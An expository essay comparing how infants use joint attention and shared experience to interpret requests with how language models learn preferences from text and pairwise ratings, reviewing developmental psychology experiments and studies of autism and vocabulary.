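# Learning what people want from text and ratings when their intentions rest on shared attention

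## Joint attention, common ground and preference learning

Joint attention is the state in which two people attend to the same thing and both are aware that they do. Infants begin to do this at around nine to twelve months, before they can talk, and people of every age use it to make short or vague requests clear. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead learn what people want from very large amounts of text and from people's judgments of which of two written responses is better. Those judgments seldom come with a record of what the person asking had seen or done beforehand, or with whom.

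Liebal, Behne and colleagues (2009), in *Infants use shared experience to interpret pointing gestures*, give an example of how much a gesture's meaning depends on the shared situation. A parent comes into the kitchen and points at her daughter's backpack on the counter. She could mean the backpack, its contents or its color. Even if the daughter knows that her mother means the whole backpack, the gesture could be a reminder about homework or a tip about where to look for some missing keys. Without any shared background, the daughter would probably say "Huh?" But if her mother has told her every day for two weeks to take the backpack off the counter, she understands at once.

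The daughter has to work out the parent's referential intention (which thing the parent means to direct her attention to) and social intention (what the parent wants her to do or understand about that thing). It is possible to understand one without the other. Liebal and colleagues report that in hiding games, apes often follow a person's point to the right container but fail to search it, although they want the food inside. Written requests also involve both intentions. Someone who types "can you fix the intro?" has a particular introduction in mind and some idea of what is wrong with it.

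Liebal and colleagues imagine a parent pointing to a backpack in which their daughter has hidden something illicit that only she knows about. If she only asked herself what is interesting about the backpack, the gesture would puzzle her, or she would wonder how her parent had found out. She needs to know why her parent thinks the backpack is relevant to her, and for that she has to draw on what they both know.

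### What makes knowledge shared

Two people can look at the same thing, and even know that they are both looking, without attending to it jointly. In *Is joint attention an essentially communicative relation?*, the philosopher Laing (2026) describes two people in a lecture theatre, John and Jane, who notice a spaniel playing outside. In one version, each secretly notices that the other is watching the dog, then that the other has noticed them watching, and so on through several layers. In the other, Jane catches John's eye, he nods toward the dog, and they smile. Only the second version is joint attention, although the first involves more elaborate knowledge of who is looking at what.

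Philosophers disagree about what the smile adds. Some define joint attention as layers of knowing that the other knows, and so credit one-year-olds with reasoning that seems well beyond them. Others call it a basic feature of perceptual experience, which critics say explains very little. Laing argues that joint attention is a minimal form of communication that depends on people's ability to catch and direct each other's attention. Siposova and Carpenter (2019), in *A new look at joint attention and common knowledge*, found surprisingly little agreement after more than forty years of research, and suspect that the term covers a cluster of different skills. The plain definition is enough for most purposes here. But if Laing is right, adding camera footage to a training set would not add joint attention, because the footage would show a model the dog after two other people had caught each other's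 eye.

Common ground is broader than joint attention. It is what the partners in a conversation know, and know that they share. Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, showed why the partners must also know that they share it, using a series of stories about a cinema called the Roxy. Ann and Bob read in the early edition of the newspaper that *A Day at the Races* is playing that night. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it in red. Ann later picks up the same paper, notices the correction and recognizes Bob's circle, but she realizes that Bob has no way of knowing she has seen it. If she now asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight, he will probably misunderstand her. Both of them know which film is on, and Ann knows that Bob knows, but Bob will think she means *A Day at the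 Races* and answer about that film.

Adding a layer (Bob knows that Ann knows) fixes this story, but Clark and Marshall then construct another in which the extra layer is in place and the question still fails. They can do this for any finite number of layers. Ann would seem to need infinitely many checks before she could safely say "the movie", which is absurd, since people say such things in a second or two.

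In Clark and Marshall's solution, Ann and Bob sit across a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it. If Ann assumes that Bob is rational and is paying attention at the same moment as she is, she can infer as many layers of "I know that he knows that I know" as she likes, without working through any of them. Clark and Marshall call this arrangement triple copresence, because speaker, listener and object are openly present together.

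People can also base mutual knowledge on other evidence, though they have to assume more when that evidence is weaker. Once Ann has mentioned that she bought a candle yesterday, she can refer to it as "the candle", because she and her listener both know she mentioned it. If they both know that they are educated Americans, each can assume the other has heard of George Washington.

This list is more encouraging for language models than the candle example alone would suggest. A transcript preserves what the partners said earlier in the conversation, and a large training corpus covers much of what the members of a community expect one another to know. Writing tends to leave out the physical scene and the history that two particular people share but never wrote down, and the backpack example depends on both.

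People can misunderstand each other even when they are attending to the same object, but conversation gives them an easy way to fix this. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define grounding as the process by which partners come to mutually believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. They quote a recorded conversation in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. On their account, he had not really managed to ask his question until she had checked it. Her "have a car?" is a grounding act, a move that checks or builds common ground. Clarifying questions are the most obvious kind, and a well-timed "uh huh" is another.

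Clark and Brennan add that people try to minimize the total work that speaker and listener do together, not just the speaker's share. Saying something incomplete and letting the partner help is often quicker than composing a perfect sentence. An underspecified request, one whose wording leaves open something the listener needs to know, is therefore often a sensible bet for a speaker who expects the listener to ask if necessary.

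Assuming common ground is riskier when the medium gives people fewer ways to establish it. People who talk face to face share a physical environment, can see and hear each other, and can react while the other is still speaking. People who type to each other at terminals have only the rough timing, the order of turns and the ability to reread. Typed chat with a language model is most like this. Letters and email lack the timing and the order too, though the writer can revise before sending.

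### How preference learning works

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text, mostly from the internet. The model learns a great deal about what people say but less about what to do for them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of people hold. A good model should know about the misconception, but it shouldn't assert it as true half the time.

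Preference learning trains a model on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. No one can write down a formula for a good response, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes preference data as a proxy for something developers cannot specify directly.

The textbook case is the version built at OpenAI by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, called labelers. The labelers first wrote example answers, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, the labelers ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine responses provides 36 pairwise comparisons.

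The team next fitted a reward model to those comparisons. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a score, r. The link between scores and judgments is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. For two responses a and b to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers a is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a one-half probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the probability to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. Fitting infers the scores from the labelers' choices. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the response the labeler chose. The loss is about 0.13 if that response led by 2 and about 2.13 if it trailed by 2. When it trailed, training pushes hard to raise its score and lower the other.

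This formula depends only on differences between scores. As Rafailov and colleagues note, adding the same amount to the scores of all the responses to a given prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. So a single comparison carries no information about whether either response was good. If both responses misread the request, the rater picks the less annoying misreading, and the pair is recorded like any other.

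In the last step the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximize

average r − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the language model could drift toward text unlike anything in the comparisons, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the comparison pairs, without a separate reward model. It scores each response by how much its log-probability has changed relative to the starting model.

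The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still presents comparisons, Bradley–Terry scores and penalized optimization as the standard pipeline for preference learning, and it also covers direct preference optimization and several methods derived from it. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes between collecting all the comparisons in advance and gathering new ones as the model changes. This choice affects which responses annotators see, but it does not in itself give them more common ground with the person who wrote the prompt.

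### The labeler's view of the request

Ouyang and colleagues wanted their model to act on users' intentions, and asked labelers to do their best to infer what the writer of each prompt had wanted. But they acknowledged that the labelers "are not the users who generated the prompts", so a labeler's interpretation of a prompt could differ from what the user meant.

They also told labelers to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. This instruction was reasonable, but it probably removed some of the prompts whose meaning depended most on a situation the labeler couldn't see. Labelers could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, but the procedure gave them no way to ask the customer who had typed the prompt. The model couldn't get clarification during reinforcement learning either, because each episode consisted of one prompt, one response and one score. A response that asked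 "which file?" would have been scored without being answered.

The method worked anyway. Labelers preferred the outputs of the largest trained model to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and a separate group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. Text and ratings evidently convey a lot about what people who give instructions tend to want. The labelers also agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, which is respectable, but this only measures agreement among people reading the same prompt. If they all lack the same piece of information, they can agree and still be wrong about what the user wants. The formula also has no term for hidden context, meaning anything that affected a judgment but is missing from the data.

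Systems have changed a good deal since 2022. Current flagship models take images as well as text. Developers also train them on multi-step tasks, such as repairing software, where a test can show whether the repair works regardless of how a rater would have judged it. "Text-only" now describes much of the preference data better than it describes the whole system. A user who pastes in a screenshot has shared part of the scene, much as Ann did with her candle.

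A listener can know what a speaker meant without caring about it. The daughter may understand that she is supposed to move the backpack and still stay on the couch. A low score does not by itself show whether the model misread the request or understood and disregarded it, and preference training discourages both. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that would know what people want and pursue something else. The narrower question here is whether training gives a model the means to know what people want.

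### Access, shared knowledge and repair

Being in the kitchen helps the daughter in three ways that are easy to confuse. She can see the backpack and remembers the last two weeks. She knows that her parent has the same two weeks in mind. She can also say "Huh?" and get an answer.

Experiments often change more than one of these at a time. *Unconfounding Common Ground*, a methodological paper in psychology, proposes that experimenters testing claims about shared knowledge must keep the information itself constant and vary only whether it is common to both partners. Otherwise, the listener who did better may simply have known more. By this standard, if a model interprets requests better when it also gets a photograph, the result shows that access to the photograph helps, but not that the model uses the fact that the user can see it too.

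Testing repair requires a separate comparison between listeners who may ask questions and listeners who may not. The result needs careful interpretation, because an answer can also supply the missing view of the scene. Repair can also partly replace shared knowledge. Clark and Marshall suspect that people rarely achieve the fully secure reference of their Roxy stories. Ann guesses what Bob knows, and the guess is usually close enough. When it isn't, Bob looks puzzled and she tries again. A listener who can signal confusion in this way may get by with a poor model of what the two of them share, at least where a wrong guess does little harm, but asking helps an assistant much less after it has deleted the wrong folder.

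Shared knowledge is the hardest of the three to isolate. Some of the cleaner attempts come from experiments with infants, who respond differently to the same gesture toward the same object depending on whether the adult pointing is the one they had been playing with.

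## Experiments on how infants use shared experience to interpret requests

A few earlier studies had found that infants use shared experience to work out which of several objects an adult means. In their pointing experiments, Liebal and colleagues made it obvious which object the adult meant. They tested whether infants would also use their shared experience with the adult to work out her social intention, that is, what she wanted them to do with the object.

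### One object, two games

In the first study, each infant did a puzzle with an adult. The board had five holes but only four pieces, and when the adult couldn't find the fifth, she left the room, saying they would go on later. The infant then played a clean-up game with a second adult on the other side of the room, tossing toys into a basket. Near the end of the game, the clean-up partner quietly put an orange cardboard triangle on the floor, equally far from the puzzle and the basket. It could pass for the missing piece or for one more toy to tidy up. After the puzzle partner came back, one of the two adults called the infant's name, said "Oh, there!" and pointed at the triangle, looking back and forth between it and the infant.

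Most of the 18-month-olds put the triangle into the puzzle if the puzzle partner pointed, and into the basket if the clean-up partner pointed. The puzzle choices are more interesting because those infants had just been tidying up and had to switch back to an earlier game. The adults do not seem to have given the answer away, since a coder who watched every point without knowing the condition could not tell which game the adult had in mind. The 14-month-olds also often put the triangle into one of the games, but their choice did not depend on who had pointed. There were 24 infants at each age.

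Liebal and colleagues suspected that two adults and two new games were too much for the younger infants to remember, so they ran a second study with only the clean-up game and one partner. When three toys were left to tidy, the partner put a new toy on the floor behind her. Another adult, whom the infant already knew from about 15 minutes of unrelated play, then walked in. One of the two adults pointed at the new toy and said "There!" Each of the 60 infants, 30 at each age, did this twice, once with each adult pointing.

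At both ages, more infants tidied the toy away for their partner than for the other adult (11 against 5 at 14 months, and 14 against 8 at 18 months). But the effect depends on few infants. At each age, 24 of the 30 did the same thing whoever pointed, usually leaving the toy out of the basket both times. The other six all changed in the expected direction. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about 3 times in 100, or 22 in 100 if one of the six had gone the other way. Pooling the two ages strengthens the evidence, since chance would produce twelve changes all in the same direction only about once in 2,000. Liebal and colleagues think the sight of someone walking in distracted many of the infants who never tidied up.

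### Working out which object

Using shared experience to identify which object someone means, the referential intention, is arguably the easier task. Liebal and colleagues describe an experiment by Ganea and Saylor (2007) in which 15- and 18-month-olds searched for an object with an adult. Later, with that object and another one available, the adult asked "Can you get it for me?" Infants handed over the object they had searched for together, but they did not do so when an adult who had taken no part in the search asked the same question. In a companion study by Ganea and Saylor, two adults each played with the infant using a different ball. When one of them asked "Where's the ball?", infants of 14 to 20 months tended to pick the ball she had used with them.

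Moll, Richter and colleagues (2008), in *Fourteen-Month-Olds Know What "We" Have Shared in a Special Way*, gave infants and an adult a more elaborate shared history. On the way to the test room, the infant and adult came across an odd object on the hallway floor, such as a modified abacus. The adult reacted with surprise and delight, and they played with it for 20 seconds before walking on without it. Farther along they found what looked like the same object under a cloth, and then again in a box in a playroom. At the test table they played with two other odd objects for a minute each, cheerfully but without surprise, so that the infant had spent equal time with all three. The adult walked to the door, turned round, saw all three on a tray, exclaimed "Wow, look!" and asked the infant to give "it" to her.

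If the infants had been guessing, about a third would have chosen the object from the hallway. Moll and colleagues report a significance level which implies that more than half of the 36 infants chose it. They also tested two comparison groups of 36 infants each. In one, infants had the same experiences, but the request came from a different adult who had seen none of the objects. In the other, infants had already played with all three objects elsewhere, then watched from two and a half meters away as the adult discovered the special one three times on her own. Both groups chose at chance.

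When an adult asked for a toy, 14-month-olds reliably handed over the one they had been excited about only if they had shared that excitement with the adult. It was not enough for the infant to have enjoyed the toy without the adult, or for the adult to have enjoyed it alone.

### Sharing an experience and watching one

It was surprising that infants did not benefit from watching the adult alone, and two earlier papers had examined this more closely. *How 14- and 18-Month-Olds Know What Others Have Experienced* (Moll and Tomasello, 2007) varied how an adult became familiar with two toys. The adult then left the room while the infant played with a third. When she came back, she looked at all three and excitedly asked for one without saying which. People tend to get excited about new things, so the sensible answer is the third toy, which is new to her though not to the infant. To give that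 answer, infants have to treat the other two toys as already familiar to her. The experiment tested what infants need to have seen before they do this.

Some infants played with the first two toys together with the adult. Others watched her handle and admire the toys alone, and she never looked at the infants. The rest played with the toys while she looked on from a distance. Each condition had 28 infants of each age. About half of the 18-month-olds chose the right toy if they had played with the adult, and about half did if they had watched her handle the toys alone. Guessing would give a third. The 14-month-olds did this well only if they had played with her. Neither age group did this well when she had only looked on.

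The younger infants paid attention when the adult had the toys to herself, but they still chose at chance afterwards. They looked at her for 41% of that time, compared with about 10% of the time when they were playing with her.

Moll, Carpenter and Tomasello (2007), in *Fourteen-month-olds know what others experience only in joint engagement*, then tested which part of playing together helps. In one experiment, the adult sat at the table with her arms folded and never touched the first two toys, but she looked at them, commented, and exchanged glances with the infant. The 14-month-olds later gave her the third toy more often than chance. They did not do this when she had stayed in the room and shared the third toy as well. In another experiment, 36 infants watched the adult and an assistant pass each toy back and forth, talking about it and looking at each other. These infants saw a full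 episode of joint attention without taking part, and they chose at chance. In the recordings that the team timed, they had watched the adult for an average of 27 seconds out of 30, while infants in the folded-arms experiment had looked at her for about 5 seconds out of 60.

| How the adult got to know the first two toys | 14-month-olds | 18-month-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Played with them together with the infant | Chose the new toy | Chose the new toy |
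| Looked at them together with the infant, without touching | Chose the new toy | Not tested |
| Handled them alone while the infant watched | Chance | Chose the new toy |
| Shared them with another adult while the infant watched | Chance | Not tested |
| Looked on from a distance while the infant played | Chance | Chance |

Some results in this table have stronger support than others. Moll and Tomasello used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the predicted direction. Even so, 14-month-olds showed only a tendency to do better after playing together than after being looked at from a distance (p = 0.088). Moll and colleagues point out that their two experiments differed in more ways than whether the infant took part.

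Infants might also have noticed the distant adult looking at the toys but assumed that looking had not satisfied her curiosity. The folded-arms experiment counts against this, because the adult only looked in that experiment too. More likely, infants of this age are bad at registering what other people see. In *Level 1 perspective-taking at 24 months of age*, Moll and Tomasello (2006) had an adult come in searching for something. One toy lay in the open, and a barrier hid another from her but not from the child. Two-year-olds handed her the hidden toy, but eighteen-month-olds did not.

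The 14-month-olds who watched two adults share a toy saw everything they needed to choose correctly, but they could not yet use what they had only observed. The 18-month-olds who saw an adult alone with the toys did choose correctly. A language model reading other people's conversations faces a different problem, because a prompt and a rating may leave out the scene altogether, and further development would not supply the missing information. The 18-month-olds' success is still encouraging, since it shows that a learner can come to use experiences it only observed, at least once it has some months of joint attention to build on.

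### Goals, helping and the comparison with apes

Infants can also read intentions when nobody is communicating. Behne, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) had an adult hand toys to infants but sometimes fail to hand one over, either because she was teasing or because she fumbled it. From nine months, infants were more impatient when the adult wouldn't give them the toy than when she couldn't.

*Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2007) tested whether infants would act on a goal that someone else had failed to achieve. An adult dropped a marker or a clothespin and strained to reach it, or tried to pick up paper balls that were too far away. In the control versions, he threw the marker down on purpose or had no trouble with the balls. The infants handed him things reliably more often when he needed them. Of the 24 infants, 18 helped at least once, and 71% of the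 helping came within the first ten seconds, while the adult was still looking only at the object.

Fourteen-month-olds did not help reliably when the goal was harder to see. When the adult walked into a closed cabinet with his arms full, they mostly left the door shut, although 18-month-olds had opened it in an earlier study by Warneken and Tomasello. An adult's reach for a marker on the floor is enough to show what he wants, even without any shared history. But when an adult asks for "it" in front of three toys, nothing she does at that moment shows which one she means.

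Call, Hare and colleagues found in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* that chimpanzees also behave differently with a person who won't give them food than with one who can't, and leave the testing station earlier when the person is unwilling. But in hiding games, apes often follow a point to the right container without searching it, whereas infants search in the right place by 14 months. Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello found in a separate 2005 study that infants don't do this if the adult merely holds her hand in a pointing shape while attending to something else.

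Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, argues that the apes fail because they would have to infer that the person intends them to know where the food is. On this view, apes can read other minds but do not coordinate with them. Apes have followed points successfully in some studies, but Tomasello replies that in nearly all of them the finger was within about 10 centimeters of the target, so an ape could mistake the point for the start of a reach. At 20 centimeters or more, apes of all species do poorly. In the one exception, the person stood between the containers and turned to face the correct one, and the chimpanzees may have walked around to see the person's face. When another experimenter stood back a little and pointed without turning, many of the same chimpanzees failed.

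These replies are reasonable, but Tomasello acknowledges that he is defending a position in an ongoing dispute. The hiding game is also weaker evidence about infants than it seems. As Liebal and colleagues note, an infant who is already searching for a toy might look in a container just because a gesture drew attention to it. Experiments that change who points distinguish infants' use of shared history from this simpler response, but nobody has run equivalent experiments with apes. Tomasello states that nobody has given great apes the joint engagement tests either.

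Chimpanzees and bonobos prefer to stay closer to a partner, human or ape, after the two have watched the same video. For chimpanzees, it makes no difference whether a human partner turned to look at them as the video began, but human children chose to be closer to the partner who had given them that look. The look works much like the smile in Laing's story of John, Jane and the spaniel. Both viewers are watching anyway, and the look makes the watching something they openly share.

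### Richer and leaner explanations

Psychologists disagree about how much to read into infants' choices. On the rich reading, infants know what they and a particular adult have done together, and use this to interpret what she means. On a lean reading, a simpler process produces the same behavior. The control conditions address some of the several lean readings better than others.

Infants do not seem to have simply carried on with whatever they were doing. The 18-month-olds who went back to the puzzle did the opposite, and in the second study by Liebal and colleagues, infants had just been tidying up in both conditions, yet their responses still varied with who pointed. Shyness towards the adult who had not shared the game also seems an unlikely explanation, even though she had only just come in. She came in at the same moment in both conditions, and when she pointed, 67% of the 14-month-olds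 and 86% of the 18-month-olds did something active with the toy, such as examining it or showing it to her.

Pointing may simply draw attention to an object without conveying anything. This might explain much of how infants respond to points, but it could not produce the differences that Liebal and colleagues found, because the finger and the object were the same whoever pointed. Krehm, Onishi and Vouloumanos (2014), in *I See Your Point*, tested this explanation on 102 infants of 9 and 11 months, who only watched two other people. One person repeatedly picked up the same one of two objects. Later, when she could see the objects but not reach them, she pointed at the one she had been picking up while a second person watched.

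After one person pointed at an object, infants looked longer, a common sign of surprise, if the second person chose the wrong one. When the first person made a closed fist instead of pointing, infants looked equally long at either choice. If the second person had covered her eyes during the pointing, infants looked longer when she chose the right object, as though they hadn't expected her to know which one it was. The infants always knew which object was right, so their own attention cannot explain the pattern.

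This is hard to reconcile with the finding that 14-month-olds learn nothing useful from watching other people share an experience. Moll and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with earlier experiments on 15-month-olds, and suggest that looking times may reflect implicit knowledge that infants cannot yet use to make choices. If so, 14-month-olds need to have shared an experience to act on a request, but may have some implicit knowledge without having shared it.

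Of the lean explanations, association is the hardest to rule out. If an infant links one adult with puzzles, her pointing might bring puzzles to mind without the infant thinking about what she means. Liebal and colleagues answer that both adults were in the room each time one of them pointed. This is not very convincing, since the infant was presumably watching the adult who was calling and pointing. They also cite the comparison group that saw the adult delight in the special object by herself. Those infants had ample opportunity to link the adult with the object, yet they chose at chance. This is better evidence, though an infant may link an object less strongly with someone on the far side of a hallway than with a playmate.

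The experiments on new toys are harder to explain by association. The correct answer in them was the one toy that the adult had never been near, so an infant going by association should have given her one of the others. Yet in the hallway experiment, infants of the same age heard much the same excited request and handed over the toy with the strongest link to the adult. Meng and Hashiya (2014), in *Pointing Behavior in Infants Reflects the Communication Partner's Attentional and Knowledge States*, found something similar when infants did the pointing. Sixteen infants aged 13 to 18 months played with one object with an experimenter and another with their mother. When both objects then appeared behind the experimenter's back, the infants pointed first to the one she didn't know on 66% of trials. In a follow-up where she knew neither object, the preference disappeared.

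Infants could handle these cases with a rule, perhaps that excited people want whatever is new to them or, if nothing is new, whatever was exciting last time. To follow this rule, an infant would still have to keep track of who was there for what, which is already a large part of the rich reading.

These experiments don't quite show that infants represent knowledge as shared. *Unconfounding Common Ground* proposed holding the information constant and changing only whether the partners have it in common. In the simpler clean-up study, the adult who came in late had not played the game at all, so an infant could respond correctly just by treating her as ignorant of it. The hallway group that watched the adult alone comes closer to the proposed standard, because adult and infant both knew the special object and lacked only the shared experience. But 14-month-olds may not register what adults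 do by themselves, so running that condition with 18-month-olds, who do, would be a much better test.

### Exclusions, sample sizes and replications

In the puzzle study by Liebal and colleagues, each infant gave one response to one pointing gesture. The experiments by Moll and her colleagues also tested each infant only once. Liebal and colleagues excluded as many 14-month-olds as they analyzed, because 11 would not take part, 12 lost interest in one of the games, and a parent interfered with one. They excluded only eight 18-month-olds. The remaining 14-month-olds were presumably the more patient ones and still failed, so the exclusions probably did not create the difference between the ages, but they make it hard to say what a typical 14-month-old would do.

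Most of the experiments described here, including the puzzle study, the helping study, and all the experiments on new and special toys, come from one department at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig, and Tomasello is an author of every one. In a later Leipzig experiment, *Infants' Use of Shared Experience in Declarative Pointing* (2010), Liebal, Carpenter and Tomasello had infants do the pointing. The 18-month-olds pointed out a picture of the kind of thing they had enjoyed with an adult, but only for that adult. The results at 14 months were mixed. These results fit the earlier experiments, in which 18-month-olds succeeded reliably and 14-month-olds succeeded when the task was simple enough.

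*Infants' Use of Intonation to Interpret Ambiguous Reference* (Osina and Saylor, 2017) adapted the study in which two adults each play with their own ball, and only partly replicated its result. One of the two researchers had also worked on the original study. In the new version, one adult looked at both balls and asked "Can you give it to me?" in either a neutral or a very excited voice. When her voice was neutral, infants should have chosen the ball she had played with, but only 9 of the 16 20-month-olds did, and the 16-month-olds split six to six. Osina and Saylor suspect that the original question, "Where is the ball?", had made it easier to tell that the adult meant the familiar ball. If the original effect depends on the word "the", it may partly reflect infants' knowledge of English rather than their memory of shared play.

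The excited voice produced a much clearer result at 20 months, when 14 of 16 infants gave the adult the ball she had not played with. Infants of this age also gave her the new object in a second experiment, where she had earlier been excited about a toy very like the familiar one. So by 20 months, infants combine what they know of an adult's experience with how she asks. The 16-month-olds again split evenly, although 14-month-olds in the Leipzig experiments had handed over new toys in response to excited requests. The group had 12 infants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest preference.

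Older children have trouble when they are the ones speaking. The review *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* reports that young children use "it" and "the" for things they have never mentioned, and give descriptions too vague to follow even after the listener asks for more. Two-year-olds do name things more informatively when those things are new to the conversation. *From the mouths of babes*, by Washington, Leahy and colleagues, reports a preregistered online experiment in which 167 toddlers watched short movies where something new happened after the parent had closed their eyes. When asked what had happened, the toddlers, who can say only a word or two at a time, favored information already in common ground.

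## Children who learn language with less joint attention

Infants use what they have shared with an adult to work out what that adult wants from them, and many psychologists think they learn their first words in a similar way. If a parent and child are both attending to a toy duck when the parent says "duck", the child has a good chance of connecting the word with the toy. But a child might also learn the word without joint attention. Many autistic children seldom share attention in the usual ways, blind children can't follow anyone's gaze, and in some communities adults rarely speak to small children directly. Most of these children learn to talk anyway, though often later.

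### Joint attention and vocabulary size

In a typical study, an experimenter tests whether an infant follows an adult's gaze to an object. Months later, the parents tick off the words their child knows on a checklist. *Do the Eyes Have It?* (Çetinçelik, Rowland and Snijders, 2021) reviewed 17 studies of gaze following and vocabulary, most of which reported a positive link. In one, infants who followed gaze better at 10 to 11 months understood more words at 14 and 18 months. But *Developmental Relationships Between Early Vocabulary Acquisition, Joint Attention and Parental Supportive Behaviors* cites a review by Astor and Gredebäck in which most studies of joint attention and language found no link. The paper suggests that results vary because researchers measure different aspects of joint attention, and because parents differ in how well they set up situations in which a child can learn words.

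Even a reliable correlation would not show that joint attention causes vocabulary growth. Infants who already understand more words may find it more rewarding to share attention, and talkative parents may encourage both. The infant's concentration may also matter more than the parent's. Çetinçelik and colleagues describe a study by Yu, Suanda and Smith (2019) in which nine-month-olds played with their parents. Infants' steady looking at a toy predicted their later vocabulary whether or not the parent was also looking, while joint attention predicted it only when the infant was looking steadily.

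A better test is to increase joint attention and see whether language improves. Several therapies for autistic children try this. Kissine, Saint-Denis and Mottron (2023), in *Language acquisition can be truly atypical in autism*, report that these therapies do seem to improve joint attention, but that a recent meta-analysis found no significant overall effect on language. The therapies may have been too short or too weak, but the result still counts against the view that joint attention drives language learning.

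Some researchers count any moment when parent and child look at the same object as joint attention, while others also require a sign that the two are aware of sharing it. Sander, Çetinçelik and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Joint Attention*, applied both definitions to the same videos of 39 mothers playing with their 12-month-olds. Under the first definition, both partners had to look at the same toy for at least half a second. Under the second, one partner had to try to draw the other's attention, the other had to respond, and the first had to acknowledge the response, with no more than five seconds between steps. Episodes lasted 3 seconds on average under the first definition and 29 seconds under the second. Of the 634 times a mother named a toy, 116 fell within joint attention under both definitions, 84 under only the first and 186 under only the second.

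The team then tried to predict how many words each child would say at 15 months. They started with the child's vocabulary at 12 months and how often the mother named toys, both strong predictors. Adding overlapping gaze improved the model slightly, by about 10 points on AIC (a measure of fit that penalizes extra predictors), and adding coordinated attention improved it much more, by about 138 points.

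Those figures make the difference look more certain than it is. The regression treats each of the 395 checklist words as a separate yes-or-no result, although the words one child says are hardly independent of one another. When the team predicted the vocabularies of children left out of the fitting, the coordinated model explained 62% of the variation on average and the gaze model explained 57%. Each left-out group contained only about four children.

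The ranking also depends on the analysis. In an earlier version with 45 pairs, *Why does Joint Attention Predict Vocabulary Acquisition?* (Sander, Çetinçelik and colleagues, 2024), overlapping gaze gave the better fit by 36 points of AIC. That version didn't account for the words the children already said at 12 months. However, adding the number of times each pair established joint attention improved both models, so signs of shared awareness carry some extra information in both versions.

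This extra information may come partly from hands. The coordinated definition includes touching and gesturing as well as looking, so it could predict better because it captures attention that a record of gaze misses. Yu and Smith (2013), in *Joint Attention without Gaze Following*, found that hands matter a great deal. They fitted 17 parents and their one-year-olds with head-mounted eye trackers and let them play with three toys at a time. The infants looked at their parent's face only 12% of the time, yet parent and infant were both looking at the same toy 33% of the time, far more than expected by chance.

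The infants managed this mostly by watching hands. At least one partner was holding a toy 93% of the time, and people look at what they handle, so an infant who watches a parent's hand usually looks where the parent is looking. Infants glanced at the parent's face somewhat more often just before following the parent's attention to a toy, but too rarely for gaze following to explain more than a small share of these episodes. The infant led 46% of the longer episodes, and the parent led the rest.

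Yu and Smith measured only whether two people looked at the same thing, which is less than joint attention as defined here. Still, their results suggest that tests relying on eye contact and gaze following can miss joint attention, since a child who does poorly may be sharing attention by other means. This complicates the evidence on both autistic and blind children.

### Autism and the start of language

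Doctors diagnose autism partly by how seldom a child shares attention with others. At age three, about half of autistic children or slightly more speak little or not at all, but by six or seven around 60–80% have developed vocabulary and grammar, often at typical levels or above. These children still qualify for the diagnosis. Kissine and colleagues point out that it would be odd if the autistic children with the best language always had to be those with the least difficulty sharing attention, since that difficulty is a central sign of autism.

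A review of 71 studies of joint attention and language in autism found mixed results. In 28 studies, joint attention predicted language beyond the earliest stages. In 20, it predicted only the first milestones, roughly what typically developing children reach by the age of two. The remaining 23 found no clear link.

Of the 28 studies that favor a lasting role for joint attention, half did not control for nonverbal intelligence, which could improve both joint attention and language, and 11 included children without a clear-cut autism diagnosis, who may be better at both. Seven of the 28 avoided both problems, and Kissine and colleagues consider only two of those seven unequivocal. Eight of the 23 studies that found no clear link avoided both problems, and some of the 23 had between 90 and 180 participants.

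They conclude that joint attention matters most when children are starting to learn language, but that some autistic children reach advanced language with little of it. The first conclusion also fits typical development, where it is unclear whether joint attention still helps much after about 24 months.

The second conclusion needs more care, because counting studies is a poor measure of how strong a relationship is, and a small study can easily miss a real one. Some of the larger studies are more informative. In one by Anderson and colleagues, children with low joint attention were more likely never to develop language, but among children who did speak, joint attention was not systematically related to how fast their language grew. Ellis Weismer and Kover found that the children with the weakest and the strongest language at about five overlapped considerably in their earlier joint attention.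 If joint attention were strictly necessary for language, the two groups should have overlapped less.

One reply is that autistic children do share attention, but in ways the tests miss. Experimenters usually designed these around what typical toddlers do, and some studies found that shared play predicted early language but responding to joint attention did not. Kissine and colleagues accept that this is possible, but say nobody has yet worked out what these other social abilities are or how much they affect language. Without a clearer description, the reply is hard to test, because any autistic child who learns to talk could count as having had some undetected form of joint attention.

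### Languages learned from screens

Some autistic children use a language that nobody around them speaks, which researchers call unexpected bilingualism. This is useful evidence because these children cannot have learned the language by sharing attention with family or teachers.

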